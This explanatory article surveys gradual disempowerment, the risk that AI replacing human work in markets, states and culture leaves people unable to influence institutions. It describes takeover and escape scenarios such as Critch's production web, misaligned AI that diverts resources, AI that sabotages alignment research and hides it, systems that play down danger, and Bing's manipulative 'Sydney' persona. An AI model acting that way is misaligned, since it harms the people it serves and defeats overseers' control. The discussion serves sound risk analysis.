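# Loss of human influence over markets and states as an existential risk

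## What is meant by human influence, lock-in and existential risk

The loss of human influence over markets and states is a possible future in which people survive, and may even be rich, but can no longer change what firms and governments do. Some philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) consider it an existential risk, meaning a danger that threatens humanity's whole future. In the version known since 2025 as gradual disempowerment, firms, ministries and armies hand one task after another to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply. Nobody seizes power, but eventually these institutions no longer need human work or judgment, and by then people may be unable to regain their influence.

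CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, imagined a small company that makes hammers. Its chief executive would like to keep the staff, but a competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers do not care who makes a hammer, so the company replaces its own people too. Suppose that a few years later, AI systems choose the suppliers, set the prices and draft the investment plans, and every week the board receives a list of decisions to approve that no director could check in time. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a board in this position that overrules its AIs might see the share price plummet because the AIs had the better strategy.

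On paper, the owners still have full influence over the company, since they can reject any proposal, dismiss the board or sell the business. But they cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, so their veto is of little use, and each refusal costs money that a less scrupulous competitor saves. They can also hardly get the company to follow a plan they have worked out themselves. The employees who might once have drawn up another plan have left, and people who stop practising a skill lose it, as Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News. The owners are not quite helpless, though. They would presumably notice if the factory stopped making hammers, and they still collect the profits and spend them as they like.

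### Influence and control

Human influence is the ability of people, individually or together, to change what institutions do and where resources go. A company may serve its owners well for years, but if they could not redirect it when they wanted something different, they have no influence over it. The literature does not always distinguish having influence from getting what one wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which gave the loss of human influence its present name, defines the alignment of the economy, culture and states as how far they satisfy what people want. It predicts that they will satisfy people less once people have lost influence, but someone could agree that people will lose influence without accepting this prediction.

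People influence institutions partly through explicit control, meaning deliberate actions such as voting, regulating, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, the influence that comes from being needed. Institutions depend on people's work, taxes, compliance and military service, so they have to take people's interests into account. People usually exercise this control without intending to. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive even between elections, and a dictator has to be careful about giving orders that his own police might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control shapes institutions more than explicit control does, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

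The boundary between explicit and implicit control is blurry. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Spending is also hard to classify. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice beside voting as an explicit mechanism, but later treat most everyday spending as an implicit one. It is simplest to count every purchase as explicit control, while recognizing that most people's money comes from a job. If employers stopped needing people, strikes would lose their force and most shoppers would lose their income, even if everyone kept the same legal rights.

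Disempowerment can be relative or, more severely, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. The hammer company's owners, who would still receive dividends, would be relatively disempowered, while their former workers might be absolutely disempowered if nothing replaced their wages. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to states. Relative disempowerment could look like a country with little crime and efficient services, whose regular elections hardly change what an AI-run administration does. Under absolute disempowerment, its citizens would live by rules they could not understand, and the state would manage them as a nuisance or a threat.

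A falling share does not by itself make anyone poorer. If people own all of an economy of size 100, and later own one per cent of an economy of size 20,000, their wealth has doubled. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life drops below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources to the ends it chose. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "potential" means.

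### Existential risk and lock-in

Existential risk has two standard definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe.

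Both definitions include outcomes in which people survive. Human extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe, and Ord includes an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions and finds that extinction is a useful concept to work with but misses some of the cases of interest. So an existential catastrophe can happen even if the hammer company's owners, and everyone else, survive.

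The replacement of people by something else is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. Ord likewise says that he does not intend to exclude our successors, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Bostrom also says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. But when an advanced civilisation survives, applying his definition still requires a view about what is valuable, because he counts the outcome as an existential catastrophe only if the civilisation can realise no more than a small part of the value it could have had.

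To be existential, a loss must also be permanent. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. In the 2013 article he called a delay of several million years on the way to a good future "brief". This kind of permanence is usually called lock-in, meaning that a state of the world persists for a very long time because the ways of changing it are gone. An arrangement that people could end tomorrow but keep because they like it is not locked in, even if it lasts for centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the opposite case on the interview podcast AXRP in 2021. He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, that workforce is much more powerful than they are, and almost everyone who does anything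 in the world is against taking the work back.

Losing influence, being unable to regain it, and the result being bad are three separate things, though arguments about disempowerment often treat them as one. If the hammer company's board cannot judge its AIs' plans this year but hires people who can next year, it has lost influence without lock-in. Humanity might also give up control permanently and be glad of it. 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems in charge of a flourishing society. And a permanently bad result can occur without anyone first losing influence. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for. Everyone agrees on one, and it turns out to be dismal.

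Anyone who claims that the loss of human influence is an existential risk therefore has to show that the loss is likely enough to worry about, that it would last, and that it would destroy most of what the future could have held. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For instance, figures on how many jobs AI has taken over can help show whether people are losing influence, but they are hardly evidence of whether people could win it back.

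### How the idea developed

The study of existential risk has included gradual catastrophes from early on. In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is sudden extinction, a crunch permanently stops humanity's development, and a shriek produces an advanced civilisation that is a very narrow and undesirable version of what was possible. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in traces. Bostrom worried most about whimpers caused by evolution, because competition could favour beings that devote all their resources to spreading and none to what makes life worthwhile. He thought this process might take a long time but still depend on near-term choices, because it could prove impossible to stop once it had begun.

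In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described how this might happen. He imagined copies of human brains running on computers and buying one ability after another from specialist suppliers, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally making decisions about their own lives. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. The remaining economy could be enormously productive but contain no conscious being to enjoy it. Bostrom presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction, to challenge the belief that evolution can be relied on to lead somewhere good.

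The same paper anticipates the distinction between absolute and relative disempowerment. Conscious agents with interests beyond work might lose their resources to more efficient competitors and die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom called even the second outcome a disaster, because the competitors would consume resources that could have gone to something more meaningful. Yet he also allowed that efficient agents might be beneficial on balance if they increased total resources by enough. These two remarks are in tension, and later writers have divided along much the same line.

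The blogger Scott Alexander (2016) brought ordinary companies into the discussion in *Ascended Economy?*. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time for sound commercial reasons. Then a fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind. Such an economy could open mines, build factories and show every sign of growth without serving anyone.

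Alexander had doubts about his own story. Because a human must invest in the first company, he tentatively suggested that every chain of ownership, however long, ends in people. A closed loop, such as a maker of mining robots and a steel producer that trade only with each other, would then arise only by accident or through small distortions that add up over many layers of companies. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy could form. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, a reply from June 2016, also argued from ownership that robots cannot multiply without permission if people own the iron ore.

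Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, brought the idea of a slow catastrophe into AI safety research, where the stereotype of catastrophe was a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. He thought failure would probably look different. In the first part, which he labelled "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and the catastrophe develops slowly. A company can measure its sales, for example, far more easily than whether its customers are better off. In the second part, AI systems develop patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and then cause sudden breakdowns.

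Kulveit and colleagues cite both Alexander and Christiano. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no coordinated seizure of power. They mainly added an explanation of why institutions have served people, which is that institutions depended on people. They also extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state. Their version requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, and competitors who will use it if others hold back, but not copied brains or accidental loops.

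There are four main views. Kulveit and colleagues argue that everyone, including the rich and powerful, could lose influence without any takeover. Others expect power to end up either with a small group of people who keep or gain influence while most lose it, which is called power concentration, or with misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers or users did not want. More optimistic writers think that societies would notice the loss, resist it and reverse it, perhaps with help from AI. A fourth group accepts that control may pass to AI but denies that a peaceful transfer would necessarily be a catastrophe. The main disagreements are over whether owning capital would keep people in control of markets, whether states would still answer to citizens whose work and taxes they did not need, what could make the loss irreversible, and whether a world in which people live well but have little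 control has lost the potential that Bostrom and Ord had in mind.

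## The case that all people could lose influence without any takeover

Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025, and in July they presented a version of it at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
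2. People keep them that way through both explicit and implicit control.
3. If AI takes over the work and thinking that institutions now need from people, both kinds of control weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. When one institution goes wrong it can make the others worse, as when a rich industry uses its money to obtain favourable laws.
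6. If the economy, the state and culture all go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

People could gradually lose influence over markets and states even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because competition limits what users can ask for without falling behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AI systems obedient would not solve the problem.

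Some of these claims are observations. Institutions rely on people today. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues collected in late 2024, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Some industries also clearly profit from harming people, and rich industries influence legislation. The claim that institutions serve people *because* they rely on them is an interpretation of history, and it is hard to test because nobody has seen a society without this reliance. The remaining claims are predictions that AI will replace people in nearly every role, that explicit control will weaken as a result, that the failures will reinforce each other, and that people will be unable to undo them.

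The labour share stayed steady through a century of new machines, which is slightly awkward for the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, so people could move on to other work. A calculator does the sum, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both, and if it can also do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into, those workers will have no other work to take. We cannot tell from past labour statistics whether AI will become that capable.

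Explicit control could weaken too, though the reasons are less obvious, since a worker who loses her job to an AI keeps her vote. One reason is that deliberate actions, such as strikes and boycotts, often depend on economic strength. An industry that many people consider harmful must now persuade some of them to work for it, but in future it could easily staff itself with competent AI. Another reason is that AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for anyone to supervise. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, which would put the politicians in the same position as the hammer company's board.

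States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide even while they needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But states and economies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they ran on human effort. This was a poor safeguard for those who suffered before the collapse, and an economy that ran on AI might not have even that.

### Why firms would replace people

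Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms, of which competition is the most familiar. If AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and the use of resources, a company whose people check every decision will fall behind one whose people do not. This goes further than ordinary automation, because a company can replace its warehouse staff with robots and still obey its owners in every detail. The owners lose influence only when competition also pushes them to stop making the decisions themselves.

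AI is also cheap to copy. A hammer company that wants a second expert purchasing manager has to find one or spend years training one. If an AI system does the job well, the company can run a hundred copies for the price of the computing power. The copies can work in any country at any hour, and the company can retrain them all when the work changes. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that can grow this way.

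The law may further favour AI over human workers. Employers have to observe minimum wages and safety standards, pay social security contributions and deal with income tax. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI systems faced few equivalent rules or costs, and they expected regulators to struggle to keep up. Governments could reduce this pressure more easily than the other three, since they wrote the rules for human labour and could write others for AI.

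The last pressure can start before AI is able to do the job. If students and employers expect AI to take over bookkeeping, fewer students will train as bookkeepers, and employers will spend less on training the ones they have. A few years later there are too few good bookkeepers, and companies have to buy AI systems even if these are worse than expected. So the expectation that AI will replace workers could be part of the reason it does.

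Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. If the real economy behaved like this, several years of rising pay would be weak evidence against the argument.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could become unable to meet their basic needs even in an economy that produces more than ever, because AI companies could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 30 of it on food and energy. If demand from AI companies raises those prices fivefold, the same food and energy cost 150, which the household can't afford even if films and software cost almost nothing. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that only people use. This would happen only if people's incomes failed to keep pace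 with prices, which depends largely on who receives the income from capital and from taxes on AI.

### Culture without human hosts

The cultural part of the argument relies on a theory of how ideas spread. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and treat it as something that evolves. Ideas and customs compete, and the ones people copy most become common. Recipes, crafts, money and ways of settling disputes spread largely because they help the people who adopt them. Other ideas spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by force.

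Until now, every idea has needed living people to carry it. A sect that forbids its members to have children lasts only as long as it can recruit outsiders. A creed that ruins its own community tends to disappear when that community loses out to its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on human hosts has limited how harmful an idea could become and still survive. The limit was loose and mainly protected the community that held the idea, since an ideology could survive even if its followers destroyed other people.

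AI could remove the limit because it might replace people in creating, spreading and selecting ideas. In the past, an ideology hostile to all human beings would soon have run short of supporters. It would not need human supporters if AI systems could keep it going. But a doctrine that circulates only among chatbots hurts nobody unless those chatbots control money or machines, or can persuade people to act for them. So the worst version of the cultural argument holds only if people have already given up much of their economic or political influence.

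Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of an idea that machines reproduce easily. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began to present itself to some users as "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that was sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and both entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the episode is rather mixed evidence of culture escaping human control, because people did most of the spreading and AI companies now usually modify their products to keep the character from appearing.

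A culture could become harmful even if people remained its only audience. Companies already test versions of their content to find the most addictive one, and AI could do this much faster. Societies have needed decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they might have less time to learn about the next dangers. People would also have good reasons to use AI. Few people have unlimited access to affection, patience and understanding from others, and an AI companion can supply something like them at any time. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, refusing to use it could cut a person off from much of social life, similar to how it is now hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer.

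Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools than ever, they can share cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures have little influence over the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish but be marginal.

It is hard to tell when a culture fails its people, because culture also shapes what they want. Kulveit and colleagues admit this, noting that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have been incomprehensible in many earlier societies. If AI gradually taught people to want what AI-made culture provides, surveys might find them satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues reply that we can still study how cultures affect human welfare, but that requires a measure of welfare based on more than what people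 say they want.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role, arguing that the whole process begins there. People govern the economy and the state according to values they get from their culture. A distorted culture therefore leads to distorted politics, then to bad regulation of the economy, then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts the culture further. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper claims that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections within a decade. The source it cites for this dates from 2014, which is too early to establish most of the claim.

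### Why institutions might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture, which people usually expect to keep all three in check, can do harm just as easily. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. Governments have used their control over information to justify taking people's property. So if companies stop needing people and grow richer, they can spend the money on publicity and on influencing laws to make it easier to replace more people.

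Even a successful correction may only move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Their main example is redistribution. A bookkeeper might earn $3,000 a month and pay $900 of it in tax. If the government ruins her business or drives her abroad, it loses that $900 a month. Then AI takes over bookkeeping and most other work. The government taxes the AI companies and pays her $3,000 a month after tax, so she is better off than before.

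But the state, which used to gain $900 a month from her, would now save $3,000 if she left. She no longer has an income that doesn't come from the government, and she would be destitute if the payments stopped. When everyone is in her position, no group with an independent income is left to object on behalf of the others. Redistribution solves the economic problem only while the state remains willing to pay, and the state faces its own pressures to rely on AI instead of people.

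The example shows that a policy can secure people's income while weakening their influence over it. It does not prove that redistribution would fail. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians court them because they vote. But today's pensioners live in states that still need their children's work and taxes.

Other remedies have similar drawbacks. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would let whoever can manipulate culture influence policy more easily. Constitutions could include safeguards against both dangers, but Kulveit and colleagues would presumably ask who would maintain the safeguards once the state no longer depended on people.

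They add that each of the three institutions has its own reasons to adopt AI. AI companies resist some regulation because it would reduce their profits. Governments compete over AI because they fear falling behind other countries, and some people who have close relationships with AI companions want those relationships to carry less stigma. None of them intends to disempower anyone. These separate reasons make it plausible that the three institutions would change at about the same time, leaving fewer healthy ones to correct the rest. But nobody has measured how strong these reinforcing effects are compared with the forces against them. Those opposing forces can prevail, as when governments eventually restricted smoking despite the tobacco industry's campaign.

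### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes in detail what an economy without people would consist of, which Kulveit and colleagues say little about. It sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is responsible, and places this story in the category where nobody in particular is. A real case from the same category is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

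The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software proves good enough to manage staff directly, and one company develops a version that can do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, machines can do nearly every job more quickly and cheaply than people. Companies that keep human workers cannot match their competitors' prices, and almost all of them either automate fully or close. Most people are pleased, because goods are cheap, quality of life rises in almost every country, and many workers leave with enough severance pay to retire.

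Fully automated companies prefer to deal with each other, because they negotiate faster than companies that wait for people. Over time, a group of them, called the production web, can supply everything its members need. Mines provide metal, factories turn it into robots and machine parts, construction companies build more factories, utilities power them, and freight companies move the goods. The web still sells products to people, but no step depends on human workers or buyers. Critch and Russell compare it to algae, which live on sunlight and materials from the sea and have no dealings with swimmers, but sometimes release toxins that harm them.

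The AI systems that run these companies learned their aims by imitating human business leaders, and pursue some mix of profit, size, market share and status. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even board members are unsure whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are well protected. Less and less of what it does benefits anyone, and it uses up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. At best, people manage to shut it down and endure decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine; at worst, they die before they can organise a defence.

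A closed loop alone would not produce this ending. Alexander's doubt about the ascended economy applies here too, because people own these companies at the start. If the AI systems shared the shareholders' aims, the web could be just as automated and closed, and it would send its surplus to the shareholders. Critch and Russell observe that neither production nor consumption would give the companies an incentive to protect people, but a legal duty or an instruction from the owners could still require it. The story therefore also has to assume that the systems' aims differ somewhat from their owners' aims and that the owners find out too late. The first assumption is a mild form of misalignment, though no AI in the story has to plan a takeover.

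Critch had told earlier versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In one version AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. He wanted to show that the order hardly matters when the pressure to produce more cheaply is the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up.

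In a third version, banks and regulators do better. Banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries must then relax theirs or become insignificant. This helps answer the suggestion that one well-run government could prevent the problem. However, all three versions end in extinction because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate the claim that the process is hard to divert without giving much evidence for it. One reviewer of the post praised the writing but thought that the goals of particular AI systems were the bigger danger and that the post drew attention away from them.

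In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work, and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. He estimated a further 35 per cent chance that people will die out because they lose control of one of the first AGI systems. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, he explained that the two figures do not overlap, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival.

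These numbers are Critch's personal judgment, not derived from a model or a survey. His main reason for the 50 per cent is that some people would accept the outcome. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that more than 1 per cent of AI developers hold such a view, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent. This evidence is informal and comes from his own professional circle. It also doesn't explain how so small a minority would prevail. One commenter objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. Critch expects the minority to gain power as the economy automates. Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on successionists. They argue that people who would hate the result can bring it about by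 pursuing their ordinary interests.

### Small harms and sudden collapse

In the accounts so far, people lose influence over institutions that keep working, and may even work better. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how institutions could instead break down gradually. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual picture of one abrupt catastrophe. Under the alternative, the "accumulative hypothesis", AI causes many smaller harms that interact and weaken society, until a shock it might once have survived leads to a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

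The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Criminals can attack power grids through internet-connected household devices. None of these problems alone would end civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts electricity on three continents at once. Already unstable financial markets crash. Riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail, and governments busy with their own crises cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

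Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic doesn't illustrate permanence well, because supply chains and travel largely recovered. A stronger reply would need to show that the survivors of a global collapse could not rebuild, which the scenario leaves as a possibility.

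Gradual disempowerment and the accumulative hypothesis both involve many small steps and no single culprit, but they would look very different to someone living through them. Kasirzadeh's scenario should produce frequent infrastructure failures, mounting unrest and slower recovery after each crisis. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, crime might fall, GDP might soar and the electricity might never go off. A prosperous and orderly decade would therefore count against the accumulative hypothesis, but Kulveit and colleagues could say they expected it.

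*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The outcomes they describe also conflict. A collapse that shut down power stations and data centres would stop the AI systems too, and any farms, workshops and local governments that survived would need human labour again. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe could therefore restore the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues fear will disappear, though in a far poorer world.

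## The case that a few people, or misaligned AI, would end up with the power

Most people could lose their influence over markets and states while a few kept theirs. When the hammer company replaces its staff with machines, somebody still owns the company, and somebody still leads the government that taxes it. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, doubts that these owners and leaders would lose their power too. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that in the convincing versions of their scenario, either the AI systems are misaligned and use resources in ways no person chose, or they obey and power ends up with whoever gives the orders.

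Davidson can also imagine coherent futures in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses influence, but he guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this estimate without a calculation, in notes he called very rough. He accepts much of the argument, including that competition could take influence from most people without anyone plotting it. But he finds this far easier to believe if a few owners of capital and AI companies remain in charge.

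Davidson's main point about the economy is that the income workers lose would go to capital owners. This matters for culture too, because people with money decide which films, news and AI companions sell. AI-made culture might exploit some of these people, but he expects its victims to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who flourish.

Kulveit answered that culture largely forms people's tastes. His example was anonymous social media accounts run by people in India or Pakistan who have almost no money but influence what some of the richest Americans think. Davidson found the comparison interesting but imperfect, since the AI systems that make culture would have human owners. But ownership may not help much. The shareholders of a clickbait company want it to make money, and they may never ask how it affects its readers, even if they read it themselves.

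### Why would the powerful compete until they lost everything?

For everyone to lose power, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies would have to lose it too. Davidson thinks that only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If AI is aligned, each of them could have a truthful adviser more intelligent than any person, and would presumably want one. The advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control, so it is unclear why they would still compete so fiercely that they lost it.

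Rival governments might be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by handing more decisions to AI, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If they faced this choice only once, both would hand over more decisions. In practice they would face it repeatedly, so each could threaten to hand over more if the other did, and holding back could become the better policy. Davidson thinks agreement would be fairly easy with so few people involved and AI to help them. Even if they failed to agree, he suggests, they could wait out the competition in bunkers and later take charge of whatever their AI delegates had won.

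He also asks for concrete examples. Companies might have some incentive to pollute more or stop producing food, but how strong would it be compared with the wishes of owners, officials and voters who want to stay alive? Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures in general terms and do not estimate their strength, so it is hard to tell whether they would outweigh those wishes.

Another critic argued that leaders would not have to cooperate, because selfishness would be enough to keep some people in power. A defender of the paper replied with a model in which two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but add that the people must stay in charge. This extra condition can only hold B back, so A should win, and the people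 in A are no longer in charge.

According to the critic, the condition barely handicaps B if its AI is aligned. That AI can build factories and gather resources exactly as A's does. It only has to keep a few people alive and let them decide what the resources are ultimately for. B would then win almost half the time.

The critic's answer is less comforting if alignment is unfinished. Suppose luck puts either team ahead by up to three months, with every lead equally likely, and B stops for a month to work on safety. B now wins only if luck put it more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. If the month's work has an even chance of making B's AI trustworthy, the chance that B's people end up in charge is one in six, down from one in two. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a short delay can reduce a team's chances when the winner takes everything.

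The critic thinks B would face this disadvantage only once, since a trustworthy AI could help make its successors trustworthy. The defender expects the disadvantage to continue, because even after researchers know how to align AI, checking that a particular system is aligned may remain very expensive, and teams that skip the check would keep winning. Much of the disagreement over competition is about whether safety puts careful teams at a disadvantage once or permanently.

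### Bad bargains and ignored advice

David Krueger, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, finds it quite easy to see how leaders could lose power. One reason is that they may fail to reach an agreement even when they all know it would help. Cooperation produces gains, but there is often no obviously correct way to divide them. Two governments might both want to slow down, for instance, but the one ahead wants to keep its lead and the other wants to catch up first.

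Leaders may also give up control knowingly. Krueger imagines someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI take over his domain afterwards and do as it pleases. If enough people accept such bargains, those who care about the distant future will have to accept them too, or lose their power before it arrives.

Davidson objected that this story seems to involve misalignment. If the AI were aligned, its owner could hand his domain to a system that kept representing his interests. Krueger denied that his story depended on misalignment, since people often sacrifice the long term for the short term. But his deeper worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI. Even if a solution to alignment existed, competition would then stop people from adopting it.

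This narrows their disagreement. Davidson would count a world full of unsafe AI as misaligned even if a safe design were available, so Krueger's scenario is not a clear exception to his claim. Krueger replied, in effect, that this makes the claim rather weak, because he does not consider today's systems aligned either. He also objected that Davidson set the bar too high by asking whether gradual disempowerment was as likely as a coup or a takeover, since a less likely danger could still be worth working on. Davidson accepted this and qualified his post.

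Truthful advisers might not help as much as Davidson hopes, either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. He did not ask, did not listen, or had other aims. A leader with an AI adviser might behave the same way. But leaders have more reason to heed a warning that they are about to lose office or die than advice about prices. The example is more relevant to a slow loss of future possibilities, which leaves today's leaders comfortable.

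### Could AI stay only partly aligned?

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other dangers if AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. The hammer company's AI might do its job fairly well, without plotting against anyone, and still spend some of the company's money on things its owners would not want if they understood them. Davidson thinks this resembles the slow failure Christiano described, perhaps with slightly better AI. He doubts that such partial alignment could last.

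Davidson argues that AI would move away from the middle ground between alignment and power-seeking because people would set AI to work on alignment. He imagines millions of superintelligent systems that think more than a hundred times faster than people and have several years to do the research. If they are aligned well enough to make progress, they will produce better aligned successors, which will make faster progress. If they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work and hide it, they are already seeking power, and the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

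AI systems might also do research that earns approval without solving anything, and make no effort to hide this. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, but he allows that this middle case could persist, or that companies could learn how to make AI truthful but choose not to. The argument also assumes that AI will be good at alignment research. One commenter on the paper suggested that commercial pressure could produce AI that is excellent at most jobs but poor at problems like alignment, which are hard to learn from data.

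Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs build advanced AI, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt it for customers. The most competitive systems pursue their own aims part of the time. Anyone who uses one gets ahead of other people, even if the AI diverts more than 99 per cent of what it produces to its own purposes. Humanity's total share therefore falls, even as each user gains an advantage.

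People in this story want to feel good about what they are doing, and they come to believe that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone's. They prefer systems that play down the danger, so companies sell them those systems. The leaders are now hundreds of people with hostile ideologies, and they have little selfish reason to stop the process because it will not kill them. They also cannot verify each other's AI. One country's AI would have to inspect all of the other's code and training data, but the other country will not allow this until it has verified the inspecting AI.

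Davidson found this story coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. Large cultural changes often happen because an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer by then. Another commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and drift out of touch, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen to almost everyone.

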